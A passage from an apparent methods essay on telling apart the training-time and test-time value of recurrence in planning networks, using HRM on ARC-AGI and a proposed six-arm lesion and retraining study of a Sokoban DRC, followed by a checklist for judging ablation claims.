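An experimenter can also independently vary the amount of recurrence in training and at test. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* did this in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule for transforming coloured grids by studying a few examples. HRM produces a complete answer, then either stops or feeds its result back in and refines it, for up to 16 loops.

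Allowing two loops instead of one raised the score by 13 percentage points, and allowing eight doubled it. These experiments changed the number of loops in training. ARC Prize then trained a model with up to 16 loops and tested it with fewer. Let $J(a,b)$ be the score after training with up to $a$ loops and testing with $b$. With a single loop at test,

$$J(16,1) - J(1,1) > 15 \text{ points}$$

This difference is also the retraining gap, $J(16,16) - J(1,1)$, minus the lesion effect, $J(16,16) - J(16,1)$. Extra loops at test had a smaller effect, so the loops were useful mainly for learning, although refinement at test still helped somewhat.

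One likely reason is that HRM learns much of how to solve a puzzle during training, so its weights may already contain most of the solution by test time. It trains on the example grids of the puzzles it is later tested on. When ARC Prize trained it on those puzzles alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Training with 16 loops also uses more computation than training with one, which could explain part of the difference.

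Hamrick and colleagues used the same crossed design to test MuZero's built-in search. They also found that search mattered more in training than in play on most tasks.

Crossing ticks in a DRC like this would require a small change to training. HRM gives a full answer after every loop, so stopping it early is a mild lesion. A DRC(3,3) is trained to output its move after the third tick, so its move after the first may be bad even if its plan is good. An experimenter could train it with a random number of ticks per move, so that it learns to output a move after any tick.

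### A six-arm study of a Sokoban DRC

No published study seems to have applied all these designs to one planning network. The study below applies them to the DRC(3,3). Each arm, or experimental condition, has five random seeds, and a full training run lasts 2 billion environment steps, as in Taufeeque et al.

| Arm | Training | State at test | Environment steps for five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Normal | Carried | 10 billion |
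| Reset at test | None beyond the intact arm | Reset every step | 0 |
| Reset and fine-tuned | 200 million more steps with resets | Reset every step | 1 billion |
| Trained with resets | Resets throughout | Reset every step | 10 billion |
| Gradients blocked | State carried, no training signal between steps | Carried | 10 billion |
| Deeper ResNet | Normal | None | 10 billion |

The fine-tuned arm also needs a control, in which the intact networks train for another 200 million steps without resets. This adds 1 billion steps and brings the total to 42 billion, or 21 full training runs. Normal training ends with a very low learning rate, so the experimenter should raise the rate by the same amount for both groups. Testing would add only about 0.5% to the total number of steps, even if every network played all 50,000 medium levels and every episode ran to its limit of 120 steps.

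Stopping the full training runs at 500 million steps would cut the total to 12 billion steps, but it would probably exaggerate the gaps, because the DRC's lead over the ResNet shrinks with further training.

Five seeds are enough to detect large effects. If scores within an arm vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two independently trained arms has a margin of error of about 3 points. A 17-point gap would be easy to detect, but a 1.4-point gap would be indistinguishable from variation between seeds. The lesioned and fine-tuned networks start from the intact networks' weights, so they can be compared with the intact networks seed by seed, which is more precise.

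To block the gradients, the experimenter applies a stop-gradient operation, $\text{sg}$, to the state that arrives from the previous step. It leaves the values unchanged but lets no training signal pass back through them:

$$s_t = f(f(f(\text{sg}(s_{t-1}), i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The ticks within a step stay connected. This arm splits the retraining gap into two parts:

$$J_{\text{intact}} - J_{\text{resets}} = (J_{\text{intact}} - J_{\text{blocked}}) + (J_{\text{blocked}} - J_{\text{resets}})$$

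The first bracket is the value of learning what to store, and the second is the value of a memory that the network never learned to fill. Breadcrumbs should help more in Sokoban than in text. A myopic language model is trained at each position only to predict the next token, but a DRC with blocked gradients is still trained to choose moves that lead to later rewards. A route that helps it choose the present move will usually help with the next one too, and the state carries that route forward. Blocking the gradients removes the training signal for computation that helps only later, such as planning a route for the second box while pushing the first.

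The ResNet should be deep enough to have a fair chance of planning within one move. By the tenth move, a DRC(3,3) has applied 90 layers in sequence. A ResNet with 90 convolutions would match this depth. If it were about 55% as wide as Taufeeque's 27-convolution network, it would need roughly the same computation per move as that network. Such a deep, narrow network may be hard to train, so the experimenter should also try intermediate depths and keep the best. Anokhin and colleagues found that the best depth for networks without memory changed with the computation budget.

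The predictions in the next table come from reasoning, not findings. They describe three pure cases: the network builds its plan in the carried state over several moves, it makes a new plan at every move using its layers and ticks, or it has no plan and follows reactive rules.

| Measurement | Plan in the carried state | Plan in layers and ticks | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, with thinking steps | Solves more levels | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
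| Reset at test | Large loss, worst where the obvious first push is a mistake | Small loss | Small loss, or a large one from walking in circles |
| Reset and fine-tuned | Slow, incomplete recovery | Little to recover | Little to recover, or quick recovery |
| Trained with resets | Clearly below intact | Close to intact | Close to intact |
| Gradients blocked | Between "trained with resets" and intact | Close to intact | Close to intact |
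| Deeper ResNet | Below intact, unless its layers can hold the whole plan | Close to intact | Close to intact |
| Editing a distant part of the decoded plan in the intact network | Changes the moves leading there, and the change persists | Changes the next move, then the network replans | No consistent change |

The last two columns are almost identical except in the final row. Scores from the six arms can show whether performance depends on the carried state, but they can't distinguish a network that plans afresh at every move from one that doesn't plan at all. The study therefore needs probes and edits in every arm, including the networks that never had memory. These would also show whether a network trained with resets has moved its planning into its layers and ticks or learned a strategy that replaces planning.

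A real DRC probably mixes these cases. Thinking steps help it, and it does much worse without the long-term memory of its path channels, so the first column seems the best guess for difficult levels. On ordinary levels the arms may differ little, since even a DRC(1,1) trained with resets solved most of them. The experimenter should also report results by the length of the shortest solution, because the medium set contains only levels that a memoryless DRC failed to solve.

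### A checklist for published claims

1. **Which quantity did the researchers measure?** Check whether the network trained at all after losing the component. "Ablation" can mean either design.
2. **What else changed?** Removing recurrence may also change the number of layers, parameters, computation per move or training method.
3. **Could the lesion have caused general damage?** Look for realistic replacement values and a control cut of similar size and influence.
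4. **Did the intact network get the same extra training?** Without this control, a recovery curve may include ordinary improvement.
5. **Which levels did they use?** Easy levels leave little room for a gap, and a network may have filtered the hard ones in a way that favours one side.
6. **How many seeds did they train, and did they choose between them?** A difference of a few points between single runs means little.
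7. **What shows that the component holds a plan?** Decoding a plan is a start, but editing it should also change the agent's later moves as predicted.
8. **Did anyone look for a plan in the network trained without the component?** Its score can't show whether it plans.
9. **How far does the claim reach?** A lesion concerns one trained network. A retraining gap concerns the architectures and training runs that the researchers tried, and neither result shows what Sokoban requires of every possible network.
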